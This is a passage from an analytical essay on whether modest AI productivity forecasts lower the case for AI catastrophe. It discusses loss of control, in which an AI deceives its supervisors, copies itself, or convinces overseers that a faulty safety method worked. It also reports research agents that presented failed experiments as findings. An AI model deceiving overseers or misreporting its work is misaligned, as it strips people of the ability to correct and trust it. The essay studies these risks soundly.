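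Karger and colleagues measured the sources of variation in the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, had argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about the economics. Karger and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is mainly about the economics.

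They go a little too far in attributing the 16 percent to disagreement about what capable AI would do. About two-thirds of it comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists may disagree about immigration or trade rather than AI. Some of it may also arise because economists imagined different AI abilities under the label "rapid". Karger and colleagues accept this possibility but think the effect is small, since the written answers show that most respondents pictured much the same thing. The finding that matters here is that views about the likelihood of rapid progress explain only 0.3 percent of the variation in these economists' growth forecasts.

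### Why they expected so little

The economists' written reasons for expecting low growth are mostly about the economy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, the most prominent theme is slow and uneven diffusion. Economists pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity, and to sectors where human labour would remain a bottleneck. Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars or climate change to offset part of AI's contribution. Some mentioned the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, and several doubted that any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

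The economists' forecasts of AI use fit this explanation. Their median forecast was that 10 percent of American working hours would involve generative AI in 2030, up from roughly 3 percent in late 2024. Even in the rapid scenario, the figure was only 24 percent in 2030, rising to 62 percent by 2050. They therefore expected people to use very capable AI widely, but many years after it became available.

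Some economists gave a different kind of reason for expecting low growth. They thought very capable AI might reduce growth by causing war, social collapse or an existential catastrophe, or by leading many people to stop working. A low growth forecast can therefore partly reflect a fear of catastrophe, and citing such a forecast to dismiss the danger would misrepresent its author's view.

### Who answered, and what the survey missed

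Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3 percent completed the survey. They set out to recruit 50 famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, but ended up with two. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and had published less in the top journals. The results changed little when Karger and colleagues adjusted them for experience and region, but no adjustment can show what the famous economists who never replied think.

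The charts of past growth shown to respondents as they made their forecasts may have mattered more. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that these could have pulled the answers towards historical rates. That would also make growth forecasts look less connected to views about AI than they are, because optimists and sceptics would both move towards 2.5 percent. The respondents' detailed written reasons make it unlikely that the charts fully explain the forecasts. Still, the survey is better evidence that people can combine modest growth forecasts with high expectations of AI than of how often they do.

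The economists also answered before most of the progress of 2026. The Remote Labor Index covers more varied work than the software jobs in the scenarios, but agents' rising scores on it suggest that the slow scenario may have been easy to exceed. The same economists might give that scenario less than a 39 percent chance today.

Karger and colleagues did not ask for the probability of a catastrophe in any of their questions about economic outcomes. Respondents could indicate one only indirectly. For the growth question, they were told to enter −100 percent if they thought the question would become invalid, "for example, if human economic activity ceases". But the survey asked only for a median, a figure that growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and a figure that it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. An economist who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent would have had no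 reason to enter −100 for any of these, so her answers could look almost the same as those of someone who put it at zero.

The low figures do set a loose upper limit on how likely the economists thought doom was. For 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, at least three-quarters of them gave a low figure of zero or more. If they followed the instructions, they thought there was at most about a 10 percent chance that human economic activity would have ended by then. Most of these economists were therefore not nearly certain of doom, but they could still have seen a risk that many people would find intolerable. The limit also does not apply to a catastrophe that kills many people, or takes power away from them, while the economy carries on.

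### "We Must Act Now"

Many of the prominent economists missing from the survey took a public position a few months later. On 13 July 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a four-sentence statement, announced in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Paul Krugman and Acemoglu signed, as did Tyler Cowen, who is well to Krugman's right.

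The statement opens, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The signers add that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They say the risks include large-scale job displacement and the opportunities include big gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such a change and to steer AI so that it complements people.

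The statement contains no forecast. Its claims about the future are all qualified by "may" or "could", so an economist could honestly sign it whether they put the chance of radical progress at 10 percent or 90 percent. Axios attributes the breadth of support to the statement's "tight and vague" wording. Signing it therefore does not imply that an economist expects a boom, or even rapid progress. But the signatures show that at least one leading forecaster of modest gains, Acemoglu, takes the possibility of very powerful AI seriously enough to want preparations for it.

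Disputes about the statement were mainly over policy. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed it but thought it too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution ridiculed it. He accepted that AI might have large effects and carry risks, but objected to policymakers steering a technology before they understood it, and said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine.

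The signatures also don't show that the signers fear extinction, since the statement mentions neither extinction nor loss of control over AI. In ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, gives the danger of "leaving most citizens behind" as his reason for supporting this one. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), which relays a Washington Post interview, reports that in August Brynjolfsson considered an AI "job apocalypse" unlikely but expected an effect on entry-level work.

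### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in the Washington Post newsletter *AI & Tech Brief*, that the acceleration in AI's abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 had surprised him, and that AI agents had become much better at coding and other simple mental tasks. He still thought it unrealistic that AI would take over 40 or 50 percent of entry-level positions within a couple of years, a prediction he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But he was sure that AI could do "10 percent of tasks, 10 percent of jobs" within ten years, and he expected the disruption to be huge.

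Ten percent is about twice the share of tasks in Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, but that share covered only tasks that would be profitable to automate. The new figure could be consistent with the old forecast if it refers to what AI will be able to do. Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese version of an essay that Acemoglu published the same month, supports this reading. In it, he expects AI to be able to replace people completely in less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. Even if he meant that firms would profitably automate 10 percent of tasks, his formula implies that TFP would rise by only about 1.4 percent over a decade.

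The essay also contains the best evidence that not every modest forecaster believes in powerful AI. Acemoglu argues that AI is still far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs, and he groups fears that it will wipe out or enslave humanity with the hype about its benefits. His doubts about what AI can do are one of the assumptions behind his low forecast. A commentator who cites the resulting one percent as proof that AI is weak is therefore only repeating Acemoglu's assumption, and would do better to examine his reasons for it.

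Acemoglu's doubts do not make him relaxed about AI. In an August interview, *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that only people with their heads in the sand could still think language models merely parrot text. He praised their mathematical proofs, though he saw little sign of wide adoption outside coding. Lichtenberg reports that he also considers the technology dangerous. By October he was attributing the danger to what he calls "distorted intelligence". In posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he suggests that AI companies may be building systems of this kind instead of superintelligence because they are pursuing impressive abilities. He also thinks it obvious that current models already act against human objectives. Readers could not infer these views from a forecast that AI will add about one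 percent to output.

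## Whether slow growth is evidence against dangerous AI

Acemoglu forecasts slow growth and still fears AI, but slow growth might be a reason to fear it less. Step 3 of the dismissal argument treats powerful AI as a common cause that both a boom and a catastrophe would need. If such AI would usually speed up growth, then slow growth suggests that nobody has built it, which makes a catastrophe less likely as well as a boom. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably powerful AI would speed up growth, just as the absence of a fever is strong evidence against an infection only if that infection nearly always causes one.

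### How much slow growth should change the estimate

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that dangerous AI will appear in the next ten years. Out of 1,000 ways the decade could go, 100 would then include dangerous AI and 900 would not. Growth looks modest in 882 of the 900 (98 percent) and booms in the other 18, perhaps because AI turns out to be powerful but safe. Of the 100 with dangerous AI, 30 have a boom, but growth looks modest in the other 70 because firms adopt AI slowly or weak links hold output back.

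Now suppose the decade ends with modest growth, and nobody can tell directly whether dangerous AI exists. Growth was modest in 952 of the 1,000 decades, and dangerous AI appeared in 70 of those, so the chance that it exists falls from 10 percent to about 7.4 percent. If dangerous AI nearly always affected growth, so that growth looked modest in only 10 of the 100 decades with dangerous AI, the chance would fall to 10 in 892, or about 1.1 percent.

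| Share of decades with dangerous AI in which growth looks modest | New chance, starting from 10 percent | New chance, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10% | 50% |
| 70% | 7.4% | 42% |
| 40% | 4.3% | 29% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 9% |

People disagree about what slow growth implies because they disagree about the figures in the first column, which depend on how visible dangerous AI would be in the statistics. Step 4 of the dismissal argument rules out a catastrophe altogether, so it would need a zero in that column.

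The economists' explanations for slow growth point towards the top of the table. If weak links and slow diffusion can keep growth ordinary even when AI does most mental work, growth would look modest in many of the decades with dangerous AI. The better these explanations are, the weaker slow growth is as evidence about danger. A commentator who argues that slow diffusion will prevent a boom cannot then treat the lack of a boom as proof that AI is weak.

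The example also assumes that the decade is over. Growth in 2026 would look much the same whether dangerous AI arrived in 2034 or never. With 97 percent in the first column instead of 70, the chance of dangerous AI falls only from 10 to 9.9 percent. The growth figures published so far are therefore much better evidence about the AI of the past few years than about the AI of the early 2030s.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the starting figure of 10 percent. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper foundation, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This objection to the figure is fair, but it weakens the comparison between rows less, since anyone who cites slow growth as evidence against the danger has already assumed, at least roughly, that the two seldom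 occur together.

Growth is an indirect measure of what AI can do, and direct measures are available. In 2026, AI began to settle well-known open problems in mathematics. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay published that year, mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. US labour productivity kept growing at roughly its average pace since 2019. Anyone who judged AI's reasoning by the growth figures would have missed one of its largest advances, because mathematical research is a tiny part of the economy and few businesses needed the result.

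AI's mathematical results remove one reason for thinking that slow growth makes danger unlikely, namely that AI's mental abilities could not have advanced far without a visible economic effect. A machine that can prove theorems is still not necessarily dangerous, since it may be bad at acting in the world, and mathematicians can check its work before anyone relies on it.

### Why the danger could come first

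The fullest case against using growth as a warning sign is *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He focuses on what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come long before any visible disaster, for example when a company deploys a system it will never manage to correct.

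Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different abilities, and the delay before each would differ. Anyone who expects them to arrive together therefore has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up. He claims only that the connection is loose and that the danger has a good chance of coming first.

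A dangerous AI might have little effect on growth because it is too expensive to use widely. AI can replace workers across the economy only once it is cheaper than they are. A very capable system that cost $1 million a day to run could not do that, but it could still give a political faction its power, and a government or a large company could afford the $365 million a year. This seems the most plausible of Kokotajlo's scenarios, because new AI abilities often start out expensive. But prices also tend to fall, so a high price might keep such a system from affecting growth for only a few years.

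Political and military takeovers can also happen faster than AI can accelerate the whole economy. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Economic acceleration requires firms to design new products, test them and build factories, often in competition with established companies.

A takeover might not even be necessary. Kokotajlo suggests that if a faulty safety method left an AI system pursuing aims its developers never intended, the system might only have to convince the people in charge that the method had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Many respected people would already be arguing this, so the system would only have to support them. Doing so would have no effect on GDP.

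Some of Kokotajlo's other scenarios involve ordinary human choices. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI research secret instead of selling it, so the technology would exist without benefiting the economy. Or AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to govern AI. He lists many scenarios because only one has to happen, but he presents them as a brainstorm, and they are not equally likely.

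He also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He argues that it was already fairly clear who would control much of the world. Yet world output growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

In the comments on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum version, a reader cited population figures which suggest that growth was already speeding up by 1700, and argued that data for individual countries would be a better guide. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, but thought that most of his argument still held. It probably does, though the precedent is loose because, as he acknowledges, it has no clear equivalent of an AI system that escapes its makers' control. It does show that a modest technological lead can shift power between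 groups of people before it makes the world much richer.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagrees about the order of events. According to Kokotajlo's later account, Christiano still expected world growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products. In the months or years before a substantially better generation of AI arrived, firms could put the current one to work and the economy would speed up. Christiano's view belongs near the bottom of the table and Kokotajlo's near the top.

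The evidence on adoption since then counts against Christiano's reason. Most firms now use AI, but the large majority of executives had seen no effect on productivity when Yotzov and colleagues surveyed them. Models have meanwhile improved so quickly that firms are often still learning to use one generation when the next comes out. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that growth may lag well behind ability, but it does not show that a point of no return would come any sooner.

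### Slow adoption as protection

Another strong form of step 3 allows that very powerful AI may exist. If people adopt it slowly, and most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, they have time to notice problems and fix them. The delays that prevent a boom would then also help prevent a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best version of this case. They expect AI's abilities to keep increasing indefinitely, and they describe the feared loss of control in two steps, in which greater ability first gives AI systems more power and the powerful systems then act against human interests. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to give AI the aims its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from gaining much power, using methods engineers already know, such as audits, constant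 monitoring, automatic shut-offs and a rule that each system gets only the access its task requires.

Gradual adoption helps because organisations normally test a system on unimportant decisions before trusting it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put one in charge of a factory.

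Narayanan and Kapoor think markets often reward this kind of caution. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was careful and became the leader. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. But they also give social media as a case in which the market failed. Companies competed to build ever more compelling feeds, and regulators were slow to respond, partly because it is very hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. How well markets protect people therefore depends on how quickly people can recognise the damage and who bears it.

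They are more guarded about catastrophe than some of their readers assume. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. A risk is speculative in their sense if it may turn out to be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements then resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no measurement today can reveal what governments will decide in ten years.

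One can call a risk speculative in this sense and still take it seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, which they regard as an important engineering problem. They consider the risk of bioweapons real but think the best defences lie outside the AI model, for example in controls on dangerous materials. They leave military AI out of their analysis and describe only what they see as the median outcome. They could be right about that even if there were a substantial chance of something much worse.

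Their policy proposals allow for this possibility. They recommend building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit harm, through measures such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also favour making powerful AI widely available, including through open release of models, so that defenders can use it and no small group controls it. They admit that wide availability could make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, harder to control. They would therefore pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

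*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the comparison with an asteroid. An asteroid follows a single path, whereas the danger from AI depends on billions of decisions about how to use it, people who will deliberately abuse it, and how many systems behave together. This makes the danger more like that of nuclear war. Each side seems right about part of the risk. Researchers may be able to discover whether a training method gives AI hidden aims, but no experiment can settle how reckless companies and governments will be.

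### AI inside the companies that build it

Slow adoption protects against dangerous AI only if AI has to spread widely before it can become dangerous. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, denies that it does. The paper argues that the boldest adopters matter more than the most careful ones, such as hospitals and courts, and that the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

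Some of the group's evidence is about how widely these institutions already use AI. In one survey, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. These figures show rapid uptake but are weak evidence of how much anyone depends on AI for important decisions.

AI companies are the strongest case because they face little regulation, understand the technology better than anyone, and can use a new model before its public release. If AI does much of their research, the feedback loop that Davidson and colleagues modelled, often called recursive self-improvement, could run inside a few companies while the rest of the economy is still learning to use older models.

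This would barely show up in growth statistics. Suppose that AI companies spend $50 billion a year on research staff in a $30 trillion economy, or about 0.17 percent of output. If AI did all of that work at a tenth of the cost, Hulten's theorem implies a gain of 0.90 × 0.17, or 0.15 percent, which is about one month of ordinary growth. Spending on data centres would be far more visible, but it is a poor measure of what the AI inside them can do.

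*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, suggests that automated research could dramatically speed up AI progress without most people and policymakers noticing anything unusual, especially in the early stages. Pundits would then conclude that the promised automation was just more hype.

AI companies have begun to automate some of their research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AI systems as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It adds that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without human help. More code does not necessarily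 mean more progress, since engineers can easily write code that teaches them nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor helped to run the best test so far of whether AI can do the rest of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. They gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in model credits, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded what the agents wrote.

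The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the research was poor. The graders gave one paper two points out of six and the other paper one point, both clear rejections. The agents tested reasonable ideas on data sets that were too small, then presented the failures as findings. When automated reviewers criticised a paper, the agent added caveats instead of rethinking the approach. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credits unspent. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same problems.

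This is good evidence that AI could not replace a research team in the summer of 2026. But two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the work, and developers have released stronger models since August. The results are also consistent with a large speed-up short of full automation. If agents can do all the engineering, researchers can spend their time on the judgement that the agents lacked.

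*Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, traces much of the disagreement to whether developers can create very powerful AI in a laboratory or need lessons from everyday use. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress in most fields needs such lessons, as it did with self-driving cars. Those who expect faster progress reply that AI can learn programming in the laboratory, and that an AI that became extraordinarily good at it might also acquire general skills, such as planning, that it could use elsewhere.

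One obstacle for the faster view is that developers can only train AI against tests they know how to write, and a system could score ever higher on those tests without getting better at running a hospital. This is a strong reason to doubt that a boom could start inside a laboratory, but a weaker reason to doubt the danger, because a system could be dangerous without being able to run a hospital. Breaking into computers, for example, is a skill that developers can test well in a laboratory.

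Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they do not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the technology, and a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They had argued in their original essay that their case holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because risks arise mainly from deployment. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to overcome outside obstacles too, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

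Narayanan and Kapoor's answer works well for obstacles such as clinical trials, which take years no matter how capable the drug's inventor is. It works less well for AI used inside the company that built it. Using a model for research is a form of deployment, and it may give the model access to large amounts of computing power and to the code of its successors. The safeguards they propose, monitoring and restricted access, would be as useful there as in a bank. But whether AI companies apply them doesn't depend on how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI, so slow growth is not evidence that they do.

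Narayanan and Kapoor's view can be tested without waiting for GDP data, because they also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes both predictions as already failing. It cites an extrapolation by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI matches the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most debates. Neither quite refutes the predictions, because the extrapolation only has AI matching the best forecasters, and changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests. But if AI forecasters clearly outperform the best people after 2027, that would damage Narayanan and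 Kapoor's case for human control far more than a year of fast growth would.

### Acemoglu's case against the safety debate

Acemoglu criticised worries about superintelligence in the Washington Post in 2021, three years before he published his low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. The estimate is therefore unlikely to be the reason for his criticism.

The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the article at length in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021). In the article, Acemoglu told readers to be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now." He pointed to lost jobs and surveillance by companies and governments, including China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, and called for public oversight of AI. He also wrote that AI was good only at narrow tasks and had nothing close to true reasoning. In a 2024 article on the AI safety debate, he again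 emphasized who controls AI and expressed doubts about AGI. Neither argument depends on how much AI will add to output.

Alexander objects that present harms are no evidence against future ones. Climate change is already causing wildfires, for example, but that doesn't mean it cannot cause famines by 2100. He also argues that work on present and future harms overlaps, since methods for finding out how an algorithm makes parole decisions could later help reveal whether an AGI is hiding its aims. Finally, he distinguishes superintelligent AI from electricity, a difference that Acemoglu's focus on control by people leaves out. Electricity also helps a police state but has no aims of its own, whereas a superintelligent AI would be a new kind of actor whose values people only partly controlled.

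Alexander is right about the logic, though he goes too far in claiming that the article contains no other argument. If AI cannot reason at all, superintelligence is probably a long way off, and in 2021 that was a respectable reason to put present harms first. That reason is much weaker now, and Acemoglu himself ridicules the idea that language models merely parrot text, so he would need a different one today. His concern about who controls AI is as strong as ever, but it is a reason to worry about powerful companies and governments as well as superintelligence.

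### What economists may be failing to imagine

In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, blames the training that economists receive. Byrnes argues that textbook concepts that work well for most purposes, starting with "labour" and "capital", are misleading about AGI. In the comments on LessWrong, Byrnes writes that economists have one set of intuitions about workers and another about machines, and that AGI fits neither because it would be more like a new intelligent species than a better tractor.

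Population growth illustrates the difference. When a country gains people, it gains both workers and customers, and most products become cheaper as firms gain experience making them. Byrnes asks economists to describe this process and then replace the word "humans" with "AGIs". One reader objected that people buy things for their own sake, whereas an AI would not. Byrnes replied that AIs could have ambitious projects, such as curing cancer, and spend money on them much as Jeff Bezos spends billions on rockets. The reader was not convinced, arguing that an economy would collapse if its companies suddenly poured all their money into unprofitable rockets.

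Several economists joined the discussion. One professor agreed that colleagues tend to assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool that people use. Another commenter thought the post was unfair because most academics in every field doubt that superintelligence is near, and a growing number of economists study what very powerful AI would do. Byrnes conceded that economists are no more to blame than computer scientists or neuroscientists.

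The criticism does not apply to every modest forecast. Jones and Tonetti allow for machines that replace people completely, and the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey had to consider AI that surpasses people at most work.

Acemoglu's estimate is more open to criticism because it leaves out extreme AI abilities. Leaving them out is reasonable in a ten-year forecast, although he could be much clearer about it when he discusses AI in public. But it also means that his estimate cannot show whether AGI would be safe if it arrived.

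## Harms that do not need large productivity gains

Acemoglu's forecast leaves out AGI, but some of the catastrophes people fear could happen without it. Researchers usually sort these dangers by cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several such lists, which tend to separate deliberate misuse, loss of control, and broader harm to society. Sorting the dangers by how much AI would have to change the economy first is more useful for judging the dismissal argument.

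| Feared catastrophe | What AI would have to do first | Dependence on AI's economic effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Help a few people with a few skills, such as hacking or virology | Very low |
| Loss of control | Become very capable, perhaps by doing much of AI research | Low |
| Concentration of power | Give one group a decisive advantage in force, surveillance or wealth | Medium |
| Gradual displacement | Replace people in most of the economy and in government | High |

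### Why damage is easier than growth

The weak links that keep growth slow in Jones's models may also bring some dangers closer. AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain to raise output a great deal, but someone can do great damage by breaking just one. Jones's example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering. Unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2 percent richer, but a criminal with the same AI might be able to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the podcast *Our AI Future*, Jones also names the electric grid as a possible target.

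The formula for an economy with weak links shows how lopsided this is. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks and σ is 0.5, which makes each task hard to replace. The table shows the effect of changing one task's output while the other nine stay the same.

| Change in one task | Effect on total output |
|---|---|
| Doubles | +5% |
| Becomes unlimited | +11% |
| Falls by 50% | −9% |
| Falls by 90% | −47% |
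| Falls by 99% | −91% |

Real economies are less fragile than the table implies. A hospital that loses its computers can go back to paper for a week, and engineers start repairs at once. Most damage is therefore temporary, while a gain in productivity usually lasts. The table is most realistic for the first hours or days after an attack on something that everyone uses and nobody can quickly replace, such as the payment system.

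Attacks also have weak links. In his May 2026 slides, Jones imagines someone using a future chatbot to design a virus that is more lethal than Ebola and takes three months to cause symptoms. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, grow the virus and release it before the police found out. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an amateur has a one in ten chance of managing each. The attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If AI makes two of the steps certain, it succeeds once in 100. A single attacker will probably still fail, but if 1,000 people try, about ten will succeed, whereas without AI probably none would.

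The danger depends on how many people can attempt an attack and how hard it is to carry out. Jones thinks nuclear weapons have been manageable only because they are so rare.

Nuclear weapons also show that a technology can do enormous harm before it benefits the economy. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, nine years before a nuclear power station first supplied electricity to a grid. A correct forecast that nuclear energy would add almost nothing to GDP for a decade would have given no reason to expect little harm from it. However, building the bomb took a government project that cost about $2 billion, nearly 1 percent of a year's American output, which few groups could have afforded.

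A pandemic can kill millions of people without large investment. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Deaths from a natural virus are not evidence that AI could help anyone engineer a virus, but they do show that the harm from an engineered virus, if someone made one, would not depend on how much AI had added to economic output.

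### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

AI can already help with every step of a hacking attack, because all the work happens on computers. On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using AI agents with software designed to test an organisation's own defences. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks took services offline, and others gave the intruders access to a network that they could use later.

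According to *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose more than sevenfold. Personal data on some 260 million individuals leaked in about half a year. This is more than twice Japan's population, so the total must count many people more than once. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes the same wave of attacks in South Korea. Many of the attacks involved AI, but the Japanese totals also include attacks that did not, so we cannot tell from them how much of the increase AI caused.

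News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests one way AI has contributed to the rise in attacks. Japanese companies used to be difficult targets for foreign hackers who did not know the language, and AI has removed that obstacle. Translation is a tiny part of the economy, so making it nearly free barely affects GDP, but it removed a protection for the whole country.

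Japan is also one of the countries where OECD economists expect AI to spread slowly and add relatively little to productivity. Slow adoption did not protect its companies, because only the attackers had to adopt AI. Defenders may find it harder to catch up. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

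The NCSC's November post also supports a calmer view. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The agency thinks good security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen. For now, the agents are also noisy enough for defenders to detect easily. AI has therefore made familiar crimes faster and cheaper, but has not yet made a new kind of attack possible. Many organisations are still exposed, because they have neglected basic precautions for years and an AI agent can find a forgotten access key in minutes.

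AI also helps people repair software. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws being found. The NCSC's warning three weeks later was specifically about attacks that used AI. Both can be true if criminals were partly using AI in place of older methods.

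The judgement that nothing is new may soon be out of date. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the testers had not planted a flaw for them to find. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

None of the autumn's attacks was a catastrophe. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) reserves "catastrophic misuse" for events that would radically worsen the future of the United States or the world, and leaked customer records fall far short of that. But the attacks support Jones's claim about timing, since a harmful use of AI grew severalfold within months in a country where economists expect the benefits to take a decade or more to arrive.

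### Loss of control

People could lose control of AI because of what it can do and how much its developers let it do, regardless of how much it has added to national output. Jones compares the arrival of very capable AI to sighting an alien spaceship near Pluto on its way to Earth. The aliens would have added nothing to GDP, but people would still want to know how to keep power over beings more powerful than themselves. Jones takes this question from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

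AI companies could automate their own research with almost no visible effect on the economy, but they still need money to do it. If customers gain little from AI, investors may stop paying for larger models, which would slow progress towards dangerous abilities. This is probably the best reason to think that disappointing productivity gains lower the risk, but it is much weaker if the gains are only modest, not negligible. A one percent gain in a $30 trillion economy is worth $300 billion a year. If AI companies collected a fifth of that, they would have $60 billion in annual revenue. Governments might also pay for more research for military reasons.

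Jones has also given sceptics some support. In SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, he suggests that if AI is intelligent enough to raise growth a lot, existential risks may also be real. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) summarises a talk in which Jones and Tonetti estimate that weak links delay explosive growth by 75 years. According to the summary, the delay may give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks.

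Jones's warning that harms can come quickly is hard to reconcile with 75 years of preparation unless the two apply to different dangers. Weak links would delay a catastrophe that requires AI that can do everything, just as they delay explosive growth, but one that requires only superhuman hacking could happen before robots can do physical work such as plumbing.

Loss of control could happen with or without large productivity gains. An AI system would face most of the obstacles to economic growth if it had to run its own power stations and chip factories before it could do without people, but few of them if it only had to copy itself, earn money online and deceive its supervisors. The strength of step 3 here depends largely on which of these a dangerous system would need to do, and nobody has shown that it would need to run power stations and factories.

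### Concentration of power

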